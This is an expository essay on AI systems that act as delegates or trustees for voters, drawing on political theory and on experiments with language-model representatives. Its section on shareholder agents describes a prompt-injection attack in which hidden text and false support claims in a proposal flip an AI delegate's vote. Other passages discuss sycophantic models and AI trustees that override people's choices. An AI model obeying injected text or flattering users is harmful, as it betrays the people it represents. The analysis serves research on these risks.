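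Maskin and Tirole conclude that unremovable officials are most useful when the public knows little about the question, when finding the answer takes a lot of effort, and when results come in slowly. The waterworks decision meets the first and last conditions. The argument from effort is weaker for an AI, because a politician may skip research that she could lose her job by acting on, whereas an AI can read the inspection records with almost no effort. Maskin and Tirole also favour judges where a majority is very likely to impose heavy losses on a minority, and direct votes where the minority stands to lose little. Yet they would give removable officials wider discretion than unremovable ones, because a removable official's choices help voters decide whether to keep her.

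There is some evidence that re-election changes what officials do. Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that people file more employment-discrimination charges in US states whose judges face re-election, and Besley and Stephen Coate, who found that electricity prices are lower in states that elect their regulators. Neither result shows which group of officials served the public better.

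Three of the model's assumptions matter when the official is an AI. First, the voters all hold the same belief, so they share all their errors, whereas Condorcet assumed that voters judge independently. If the town's residents did so, p could be as high as 0.98, and a direct vote would beat every official in the table. Second, the officials never make factual mistakes. Suppose an AI is right about the facts 90 per cent of the time and has the right aims with probability 0.8. Its chance of a correct decision is then 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so it beats the public only when p is below 0.74. Third, voters who remove an official draw a new one at random, but a town that replaces its AI with another product built on the same underlying model may get the same faults.

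The model also suggests why consulting several AI systems at once could help. Maskin and Tirole consider candidates who know the right choice, must keep their promises and will promise only what they prefer. With many candidates, the choice that most promise is almost certainly the right one. If eleven AI systems each had an independent 80 per cent chance of recommending the right budget, the majority would be right about 99 per cent of the time. However, systems that had learned to recommend whatever gets them selected would all promise the tax cut. Even honest systems from different companies may share errors if they learned from the same data.

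The models so far assume that voters judge officials in a fixed way. In *Delegates or trustees?* (Fox and Shotts 2009), politicians differ in both competence and policy preferences, and the kind of representation voters get depends on which they select for. Selecting for competence encourages politicians to act as trustees, while selecting for shared preferences encourages them to act as delegates. Voters are most likely to select for competence when they are fairly certain what politicians' preferences are. Those preferences need not match the voters' own for voters to reward a trustee.

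This gives developers a reason to make an AI's objectives easy to check. Residents who know that an AI puts somewhat more weight on maintenance than they do can allow for that and judge it on its forecasts. If they don't know its objectives, they can't tell whether a refusal to cut the payments reflects good information or a hidden bias, so they have reason to reward only obedience.

### What people would want if they knew more

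In Maskin and Tirole's basic model, voters would choose the right policy if they knew what the official knows. The problem is harder when what people want is a poor guide to what is good for them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the most ambitious proposal for a trustee in such cases, which is that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

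In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this serves Fred better by giving him box B. This resembles the robot in Milli and colleagues, which tries to work out what the person giving an order wants. Yudkowsky goes much further, because that robot treats a person's values as fixed, while his AI would also work out how those values would change with more knowledge and reflection.

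The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to block an action more easily than they could bring one about. He also wanted the AI to hold back where its predictions were uncertain or where a person's extrapolated wishes conflicted with one another, and he discussed letting a human check the predicted outcome and veto it. He later described the proposal as a goal for a mature technology, unsuitable for the first advanced AI.

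In the town, extrapolation would change the votes of residents who had not seen the inspection records. It might also change the votes of those who distrust the forecast, if they would come to trust it after studying how the AI made it. It would probably not change the vote of a family that is moving away before the pipes fail, unless reflection also made them care more about the neighbours they leave behind. That could depend on how much reflection the AI assumes. Residents might choose one budget after an afternoon with the inspection records and another after thirty years of moral reflection, and they have not decided which of the two the AI should follow.

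The philosopher David Sobel raised a related difficulty in 1994 for theories that define a person's good as what they would want with full information. To compare two very different lives, a fully informed adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences change each other when one mind has both, so the adviser's verdict could depend on the order in which they occur. An AI would face this problem for every resident, and would again have to choose an aggregation rule to combine the results.

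The most serious practical problem is that residents can check whether an AI followed their votes, but not whether it is right about what they would have wanted after thirty years of reflection. An AI with a mistaken or self-serving model of them could justify any decision by claiming that they would agree if they were better informed. A more modest version of the proposal would be more useful because people could test it. The AI could predict how residents would vote after reading the inspection records, then show the records to twenty residents chosen at random and compare their votes with the prediction.

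### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant" for forcing them to do anything. He reasoned that people usually know their own circumstances better than outsiders do and care more about the result. He also thought that choosing for oneself is valuable in itself, so a person forced to follow good advice would lose something even if every outcome improved.

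Better forecasts address only part of this. An AI with the inspection records knows more about the pipes than the residents do, but each household knows more about its own debts, plans and fears. The second reason would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake. The sixty could accept that the tax cut will cost them money and still object to being treated as unfit to run their own town.

Defenders of trustees can reply that some interference respects a person's will. Mill himself allowed that someone may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not fully voluntary, from hard paternalism, which also overrides informed and voluntary ones. Soft paternalism can justify a short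 delay while residents read the inspection records, but not refusing the tax cut once they have understood them. An AI that can explain the danger to everyone in an afternoon will seldom have to act before it can warn them.

Another reply is that people sometimes ask to be constrained. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. A town that votes 90 to 10 for an AI to protect the waterworks has done something similar. The comparison is weaker for the ten who voted against it and for anyone who moves to the town later, because other people imposed the constraint on them.

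One could also argue that the waterworks case isn't mainly about paternalism, because Mill's principle protects choices that chiefly affect the chooser, and stopping the payments would also harm the forty. But if the AI refuses the cut only because the sixty will regret their choice, it must answer Mill's objection in full.

Mill also thought that people develop judgment by using it. Residents learn something about forecasts when they vote for a tax cut and then pay for burst pipes, and they would miss that lesson if the AI prevented every mistake. Their votes might then become less accurate over time, which would appear to justify giving the AI more discretion. The town could reduce this risk by recording residents' forecasts each year and later publishing them beside the AI's forecasts and the actual repair bills.

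## An experiment comparing language models as delegates and as trustees

Theories of representation do not predict how a language model will behave when told to act as a trustee. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models vote on US policy questions for invented people, first as delegates and then as trustees. The trustees mostly agreed with experts more often than the delegates did. On questions that divide experts, they also agreed more often with the models' own opinions. The experiment cannot show whether these were separate effects.

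### How the models voted

The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. They chose ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage, universal healthcare and more immigration. They added five topics on which experts largely agree: school vaccination, fluoride in water, genetically modified food, free trade and limits on carbon emissions. They also wrote an opposing version of each proposal.

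The experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, and their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. To find each model's default stance, the researchers first asked it whether a policy would benefit society, without describing any voter. As a delegate, the model predicted a person's vote from their biography. The researchers tried five wordings of the delegate instruction. As a trustee, the model scored each outcome from 0 to 100 by how good it would be for the person, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

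Three of the six trustee prompts asked for one short-term and one long-term score:

Utility = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The other three asked for a score for each of six five-year periods, numbered t = 0 to 5:

Utility = sum, over all six periods, of α^t × score in period t

The trustee votes yes if "yes" has the higher utility. The weight α has opposite meanings in the two formulas, since setting it to 1 counts only the short term in the first but all thirty years equally in the second. Fulay and colleagues average the results of both methods and describe them as weighted towards the long term. They presumably reversed one of the scales before averaging, but do not say so.

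One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it gave "yes" a score of 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" 75 and 50. The first formula therefore gives a "yes" whenever the short term gets less than half the weight.

The time horizon made no difference for Margaret, a Republican in poor health. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65, but gave the pension scores of 85 and 90 for her, compared with 50 and 40 for going without it. Her trustee therefore votes yes at every value of α. The trustee disagrees with the delegate because its prompt is about her interests instead of her vote.

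### What changed when the delegates became trustees

The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's default stance. The figures for groups of voters combine all four models.

| Model or group | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
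| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The net rise came entirely from Republicans, since the small gain among independents did not make up for the fall among Democrats. The gap between the two parties shrank from 73 percentage points to 24, so the trustees' votes depended much less on whom they represented. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. If every personal agent in a group vote had run on one of these models, the vote would have been nearly unanimous even though the electorate was divided.

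On the expert-consensus policies, agreement with experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent for Republicans and from 79 to 88 per cent for people on low incomes. The gain was 17 points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku, but GPT-4o mini agreed with experts less often as a trustee than as a delegate. Fulay and colleagues conclude that larger models change more between the two roles, and suggest that a trustee needs a certain level of reasoning ability.

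### Why the gain in expert agreement is hard to interpret

The models' default stances already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases (ten statements and four models), which may explain the apparent benefit of trustees, that they follow the evidence where it is clear. The exception was Claude Sonnet, which rejected a statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe, and also rejected a ban. A trustee that weighed the evidence on topics such as fluoride would therefore have voted almost the same way as one that ignored the voter and repeated its own opinion.

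The opposing versions of each proposal suggest another explanation, that some trustees simply leaned towards "yes". The next table splits the change on contested policies by the model's default answer, using the agreement rates Fulay and colleagues publish for each statement.

| Model | Change where the default was "yes" | Change where the default was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | about +22 points | about +11 points |
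| Claude Haiku | about +31 points | about +2 points |
| GPT-4o | about +30 points | about +12 points |
| GPT-4o mini | about +35 points | about −20 points |

The two columns differ widely for the small models, though they should be similar if the trustees were only returning to their defaults. As a trustee, Claude Haiku voted to allow genetically modified food every time, but also voted to ban it 86 per cent of the time. Contradictions like this cancel out in the averages, which may be why the smaller models seemed to change less. The two larger models moved towards their defaults in both columns, so a lean towards "yes" explains only part of their shift.

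The definition of utility also matters. Several prompts describe it as a person's overall benefit, including money, relationships and career, without mentioning what the person thinks a government ought to do. Margaret may believe that people should save for their own old age even though a state pension would help her, and a trustee that scores only her benefit will overrule that belief. This may also explain the large change among people on low incomes, because universal healthcare, housing and pensions would all help them financially. If so, the trustee reports their material interests correctly but wrongly treats those as their only interests.

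Nobody can check the scores, because the people are fictional and the same model scored the outcomes and determined the votes. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees served anyone's interests.

### How accurate the delegates were

The rise from 19 to 62 per cent among Republicans is only as reliable as the 19 per cent figure. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' estimates of party opinion with US survey averages and found that most models placed Republicans and Democrats too far apart. If real Republicans with these biographies agreed with the defaults on 35 per cent of votes, the rise would be 27 points instead of 43. The same error could account for the whole fall among Democrats.

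Small details in a biography can produce this exaggeration. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built simulated social media users from real survey answers. When the users were given full descriptions, they split almost completely by party. When the researchers removed a few statements about party, past votes and the politicians a person loved or hated, links between the parties rose towards the levels seen on Twitter, although the descriptions still included each person's ideology. The biographies in the delegate experiment also mention party, and nobody has rerun that experiment without the party label.

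Tests on real voters give a better idea of the likely errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how thousands of Americans had voted in three presidential elections. The models were right about 85 per cent of the time, but their estimate of a demographic group's vote share could be wrong by 10 points or more. Telling a model to be fair did not help, and could double a group's error. Predicting policy opinions is harder than predicting a choice between two candidates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested models with extra training for the task. They predicted which of two policies a person preferred 70 to 77 per cent of the time, and did better for liberal and more educated people. The votes cast for conservatives in the delegate condition of the experiment comparing delegates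 and trustees are therefore probably among its least reliable.

### Political slant in newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models, and the four original models are now several generations old. But newer measurements show whether current models still have the default stances that the trustees moved towards.

Most of them still lean modestly left on US questions. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 contested issues without knowing which model wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. The gap was 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.01 for Grok 4.1. Telling GPT-5.4 to give each side a paragraph removed nearly all of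 its slant, with scores of 0.69 and 0.68. Presenting both sides works for a chatbot answer, but a trustee has to vote one way or the other.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) used longer role-play conversations and also found that seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok's slight lean to the right was not statistically significant. Averages like these can hide strong positions on particular issues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare and immigration but strongly conservative on policing.

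The slant also depends on how researchers measure it. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and found all of them left of the parliament's centre. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries, and most matched centre or centre-right parties most closely. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. The statements in the delegate experiment are short and general, like questionnaire items, so a model's answers to them may be a poor guide to how it would vote on a detailed budget.

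A language model that leans left by default does not necessarily give left-leaning advice to a particular person either. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of a sample of German voters. A method based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to 20 per cent, and 15 per cent of the voters said they had voted for it.

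### Delegates and sycophants

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Fulay and colleagues see it as the same kind of failure as a delegate's excessive obedience, because both favour what a person wants now over what would be good for them. The comparison is useful but misses a difference in honesty. If a resident of the town tells her AI to vote for the tax cut, an obedient delegate can still warn her that the pipes will probably fail, whereas a sycophantic AI would tell her that they are fine. A trustee can also be sycophantic if it rates whatever a person already believes as good for them.

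Sycophancy also makes it harder to say what a model's own view is. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the same 500 survey questions to six models and changed only what the questioner said about themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of questions. The figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

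The models mostly guessed that an unidentified questioner was a researcher or pollster, and on a smaller set of questions they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted 75 per cent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that a model's default stance is partly an attempt to please an imagined academic. The evidence is suggestive, though a model might also report its own answer as the one the questioner wants. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, the trustees in the earlier experiment may have been reverting to what they expected a researcher to approve of, and the same trustee might vote differently if Maria herself wrote the prompt.

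### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test needs questions on which the evidence goes against the model's slant. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected 878 findings from economics journals on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. They asked 20 models to predict each finding. On average, the models were right 70 per cent of the time when the result fitted the pro-intervention view and 60 per cent when it fitted the pro-market view. Slant can therefore make a model worse at judging facts, which a trustee is supposed to do well. Three recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better on the pro-market results, so the problem may be shrinking.

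Researchers can also change a model's default stance and see whether its votes change. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on simulated debates between Republicans and Democrats in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. After they trained a small model on answers written from a Republican viewpoint, characters from both parties rated climate change as a less serious problem, although their biographies had not changed. This supports the idea that a model's default stance affects the votes it casts for others. It also suggests that the default affects delegates, because these characters were supposed to express their own party's views.

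A new experiment could give trustees a written briefing on each policy and make one change at a time. The explanations predict different results.

| Change | If the trustee follows evidence | If it returns to its default | If it leans towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The briefing reports the opposite findings | It switches sides | It keeps its position | It keeps its position |
| Extra training reverses the default, with the same briefing | It keeps its position | It switches sides | It keeps its position |
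| The proposal has the opposite wording | It keeps its position | It keeps its position | It switches sides |

Real trustees would probably show a mixture, and the size of each change would indicate how much each cause matters. The experimenters would need to check that the extra training had changed the model's opinions but not its factual beliefs, since otherwise the second row would not separate the two.

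The voters should be real people who vote before and after reading the same briefing. Researchers can then check whether the trustee predicts the informed votes better than the delegate does. A different model, or the voters themselves, should score the outcomes.

Before giving its AI any authority, the town could run the first test by replacing the inspection records with a set that shows the pipes in good condition. If the AI still refused the tax cut, its forecast would not be the reason.

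## AI agents that deliberate and vote for individuals

The experiment on delegates and trustees used fictional voters, who could not object to how a model voted for them. Researchers have since built personal agents for real people, who can check what the agents do in their name. These agents have joined online deliberations, simulated the ballots of absent voters and answered questions about household energy. Their designers mostly intend them to act as delegates. But no agent has information on what its principal (the person it represents) thinks about every question, and most designs require it to answer even when that information is missing.

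### How a personal agent works

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe how it works:

1. The agent interviews its user and writes a profile in ordinary prose, which it reuses in every deliberation.
2. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations. It joins those it thinks it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. Users can also send it to a particular topic, and it then interviews them about that topic first.
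3. Agents may propose statements for the whole group to adopt, and each agent ranks all the proposals.
4. The site combines the rankings into a single winning statement.
5. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a language model considers most likely to have misrepresented them.

The fourth step aggregates the rankings with the Schulze method, which selects the option that beats every other option head to head, if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, the method gives less weight to the narrow ones. Suppose 100 agents rank three statements, and A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The method sets aside the narrowest result, C's win over A, and selects A.

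Anyone can propose a new statement after others have ranked the existing ones. The site then places the new statement in the middle of each earlier ranking until the agent next reviews it. Until then, some of the votes on that statement do not reflect the judgment of any user or agent.

Other designs learn from records of people's choices instead of interviews. The first chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes models trained on choices that Brazilian volunteers made between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. These models predicted a person's other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone backed the candidate on their own political side. An agent with a good record of someone's choices can therefore represent views that a party label would miss.

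### Judging an agent by the group's decision

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that testing whether an agent writes what its principal would have written is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because an agent need not copy a person's spelling or tone, and too lenient because small errors can grow over several rounds. For example, an agent that accepts a first draft slightly too readily changes the second draft, and everyone else then responds to a different text.

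Their criterion is that an agent should produce the group outcome its principal would have produced in person. They test this by comparing the expected value of the outcome when people take part with its expected value when agents replace some or all of them. An agent's error is the largest such difference across all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration.

Researchers tested whether language models could stand in for individuals, using records from the Habermas Machine. They trained models on criticisms that 1,828 participants had written of draft group statements, then had the models write criticisms for 462 other people. Another model estimated how much each person would agree with the revised statements. Estimated agreement was about the same whether the criticisms came from the trained models or from the people themselves, but noticeably lower when they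 came from untrained models.

The test was also fairly easy because each agent had already read its principal's opinion on the question. One trained model agreed with a draft about a wealth tax and wrote that it captured the nuances well, but the real participant had warned that a severe tax would drive wealthy people abroad. A larger trained model did mention that risk.

Matching the group's decision is a weak test of an agent when one person can rarely change that decision. Replacing one participant, even with a small untrained model, made little difference to how similar the final statements were, probably because the Habermas Machine tends to disregard unusual criticisms. In the town's 60 to 40 vote on the tax cut, any one agent could vote against its resident's wishes without affecting the result. The test is more useful if researchers replace many people at once, or include a procedure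 in which every wrong vote changes the odds, such as drawing one ballot at random.

Jarrett and his co-authors wanted such agents for simulations that would help people improve decision procedures before using them. They did not recommend replacing people who are accountable for a decision with agents.

### Opinions that resemble one another

By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. To see whether agents were expressing their users' particular views, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum similarity between two texts.

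| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From the stored profile, without consulting the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions as similar to one another as those from the site's own agents.

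The most likely explanation is that agents with little information about their users wrote what their underlying model would have written for anyone. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who ask for an interview may hold stronger or more unusual views than those who let their agent write without one. The measure also compares texts rather than positions, so it could rate two opinions as similar even if they reach opposite conclusions. A better test would interview a random half of the users on a topic and then compare what all the agents wrote.

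Users could revise the opinions their agents submitted, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted one on the site, only eight ever did. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. Correcting the profile affects only what the agent writes afterwards. If an agent has misrepresented its user in thirty deliberations, the user has to find and correct all thirty, so users of more active agents can have more to correct.

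Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, one of which had a single model read all the opinions and write a statement. Two judging models decided which statement represented each agent better, and preferred Habermolt's in 62 and 93 per cent of the comparisons on which they gave a consistent answer. But the judges worked from the agents' profiles and opinions, so a statement could score well by matching opinions the users did not hold. The winning statements were also vague, averaging 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could put them into practice. Naming a deadline or a responsible body makes a statement more useful, but gives some agents a reason to rank it lower.

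### Standing in for absent voters

An agent might be most useful to someone who would otherwise not vote. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested this in *Generative AI voting* (2024; published in a journal in February 2026), using real ballots from US presidential elections and from Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents voted in 2023 on how to spend part of the public budget. The researchers gave six language models the voters' survey answers and had the models fill in ballots on the voters' behalf.

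The models matched people's choices about 84 per cent of the time when there were two candidates. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, the match between each person's real ballot and the model's version was only about 6 per cent, on a measure that compares preferences between pairs of projects. The models were also less consistent than people across different kinds of ballot. All six models are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

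The winning projects matched much better than the ballots did. Under two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's method, the match averaged about 70 per cent, well above the figure for funding the most popular projects. Majumdar and her co-authors conclude that a fair voting rule protects the outcome from the models' errors.

That conclusion is right about the outcome, but it doesn't show that the agents represented anyone well. With 80 per cent of Aarau's voters absent, equal shares still chose 84 per cent of the original winners, partly because cheap projects need few supporters. A rule this stable when ballots are missing will also be stable when many are wrong. A resident whose agent voted for the wrong projects has still lost her vote, even if the town funds almost the same list.

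The stronger evidence comes from comparing different groups of absentees. The researchers used survey answers to identify people likely to abstain because they had little interest in politics, few digital skills or little trust in institutions. Without these people's ballots, some projects lost that would otherwise have won. Agents voting for these likely abstainers restored more of the original result than agents voting for randomly chosen absentees did. Majumdar and colleagues intend such agents for people who want to take part but face a barrier, not for people who choose not to vote. An agent's designer would have to distinguish between the two.

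Absence causes further problems when the same group votes repeatedly and the voting rule keeps a tally of who has won. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* trained an agent on each voter's preferences to vote only when that voter was absent. The study measured the longest run of decisions that went against a voter, how unequally influence was spread, and whether people won as often as the size of their group warranted. By this last standard, each of the town's forty would be due a win in four of every ten decisions. Low turnout worsened all three measures. When agents voted for absent voters, the results were typically not significantly different from those with everyone present.

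These agents avoid a problem with human proxies, who can accumulate votes. If Ana gives her vote to Ben, and Ben gives both votes to Carla, Carla casts three. Each agent votes for only one person and cannot pass the vote on. But if all the agents run on one model, its developer may have more influence than a proxy like Carla ever could.

### Bargaining for someone who is not there

An agent in a discussion has to decide when to argue and when to give way. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, examines how such choices affect the result. The researchers first had agents representing simulated people write policies on groups of AI agents that work together. In 1,000 deliberations, the agents agreed so readily that each discussion ended at the earliest possible round.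 This may be because general statements are easy to accept, but it also suggests that agents left to themselves are poor at sustaining a disagreement.

The researchers therefore gave the agents a fixed budget to divide among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. They measured an agent's success by how closely the final budget matched what its simulated principal wanted. If a resident wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group settles on 25 per cent each, the match is 80 out of 100, because 20 per cent of the money is not where she wanted it.

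Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, several features of an agent raised its principal's influence:

- It wrote longer messages.
- Its principal had told it to be less cooperative.
- It stated the preferred budget in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly.
- It spoke later in each round.
- It ran on Claude Opus 5, which gained more influence than the other four models. Mistral Large gained the least.

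Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

None of these features makes a principal's wishes more deserving. A system could remove some of them by limiting message length, changing the speaking order and giving everyone the same model. Cooperativeness is harder to equalise, because a person may have good reasons to be stubborn about one issue and flexible about another. Someone who knows that stubbornness works can also ask their agent to be stubborn on every issue. If everyone did this, nobody would gain an advantage and the group would probably find it harder to agree.

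Discussion also makes it difficult for an agent to be a pure delegate, because the agent hears arguments that its principal has not heard and must decide whether to concede. Burke objected to binding instructions for this reason. An instruction to be cooperative lets the agent concede but doesn't specify which arguments should persuade it. The principal could instead set limits in advance, such as never accepting less than 30 per cent for the waterworks, or ask the agent to check with them before making a large concession.

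### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and his co-authors then recruited 746 people in the United States, who each tried three ways of producing a budget for AI safety. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that represented simulated people. In another, a personal agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget using that interview and four simulated ones.

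Participants gave average satisfaction ratings of 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the personal agent and 6.1 for the single system. They rated the first two about equally fair, and both fairer than the single system. Anthis and colleagues calculate that personal agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single system and taking part directly, based on a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. When participants compared all three processes at the end, the figure was only 58 per cent.

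Participants who took part directly were in a discussion with only AI agents, and some found it hard to keep up. Participants split evenly when asked to compare a personal agent with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried. The study therefore can't show how a personal agent compares with an ordinary public meeting.

Most participants thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately. Perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves, so a more accurate agent might not remove that preference. One participant complained of having "no agency", which is close to Mill's view that choosing for oneself has value apart from the result. Direct discussion also changed people's minds slightly more, moving their own preferred budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them.

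Assertiveness mattered to participants too. One felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents viewed being represented more favourably. If developers competed to satisfy individual users, they would have an incentive to build stubborn agents, even though groups need some agents to compromise.

### Voting for shareholders

Shareholder votes could be an early use for personal agents, because few small investors vote and the managers of investment funds usually vote on their behalf. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2 per cent of those eligible did so. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an agent that learns their preferences. An agent could learn, for instance, that an investor supports climate measures except in the industry where she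 works. It would report each vote with its reasons, and she could correct it. The fund would weight each agent's vote by the size of the investor's holding.

The agents estimate the probability that each investor would support a proposal. The fund can round each probability to a yes or no, or count it as a fraction of a vote, and this choice could greatly change the tally. Suppose 100 investors with equal holdings each have a 60 per cent chance of supporting a proposal. Rounding gives 100 votes to none, which hides the agents' uncertainty and makes the investors look unanimous. Using the probabilities gives 60 to 40.

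The paper describes these agents as delegates, but also expresses the hope that they will eventually predict how investors would vote with much more time and knowledge. An agent that voted on such a prediction would be a trustee of the kind Yudkowsky proposed. To keep the investor in charge, Fulay and colleagues suggest showing her the predicted informed choice and letting her accept or reject it. However, investors who had to consider hundreds of such predictions a year might stop reading them, which would make the agent a trustee in practice.

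People who write proposals can also try to influence the agents directly. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes how a political scientist gave a language model an account of his views on corporate governance and asked it about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. In about ten minutes, he found a way to change its recommendation to yes by adding text to the proposal that human readers could not see. The text contained an instruction and false claims about who supported the proposal.

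He also built an adviser that followed the published principles of ISS, a firm that recommends how shareholders should vote. It agreed with the firm on more than 90 per cent of 35 real proposals, but small changes in its instructions noticeably altered that figure. Most attempts to change its votes by rewording proposals failed, but adding a plainly visible section that claimed support from large investors changed its vote on one proposal.

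An agent that falls for such a trick acts on the judgment of whoever wrote the proposal. The danger grows with the number of people who rely on the same model, because one successful trick could change all their votes. Agents can discount claims about who supports a proposal and focus on what it would do. The third chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which tested similar attacks on AI-written group statements, found that reasoning made models more resistant. A fund could also run each agent on several wordings of the same proposal and ask the investor how to vote if the agent's votes differ.

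### Trusting an agent one helped to build

People may be poor judges of whether their agent represents them well. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the United Kingdom help build agents to express their preferences about household energy. They corrected a draft description of themselves, tried the agent on three questions and refined it where it went wrong. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

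Fell then gave the people and their agents the same new questions separately. Agreement between person and agent ranged from nearly complete to almost none across participants. When asked whether they supported a proposal, people sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did and more often expressed strong views. On a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available, the agent was in favour whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides. People worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents, which had no information about their principals' cars, wrote about the benefits to the electricity grid.

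Fell suggests several reasons for the overtrust. The participants had seen their agents improve during the interview and perhaps felt some pride in them. People also tend to accept flattering general descriptions as personal ones. Some participants came to agree with their agents by changing their own opinions after reading what the agents wrote, because they thought the agents had put the matter better.

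The study is small, and people's opinions on unfamiliar energy questions can change from week to week, so even a perfect agent would have disagreed with its user sometimes. But random changes of mind would not make the agents so much more alike than the people. No participant could have noticed this similarity from their own results, because each saw only one agent. The DeepMind participants' approval is open to the same doubt. Developers can detect the problem only by comparing agents across many users.

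### When the model fills the gaps

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, provide a simple model of what happens when an agent knows only part of what its principal thinks:

Position the agent expresses, on average = λ × the person's position + (1 − λ) × the model's prior

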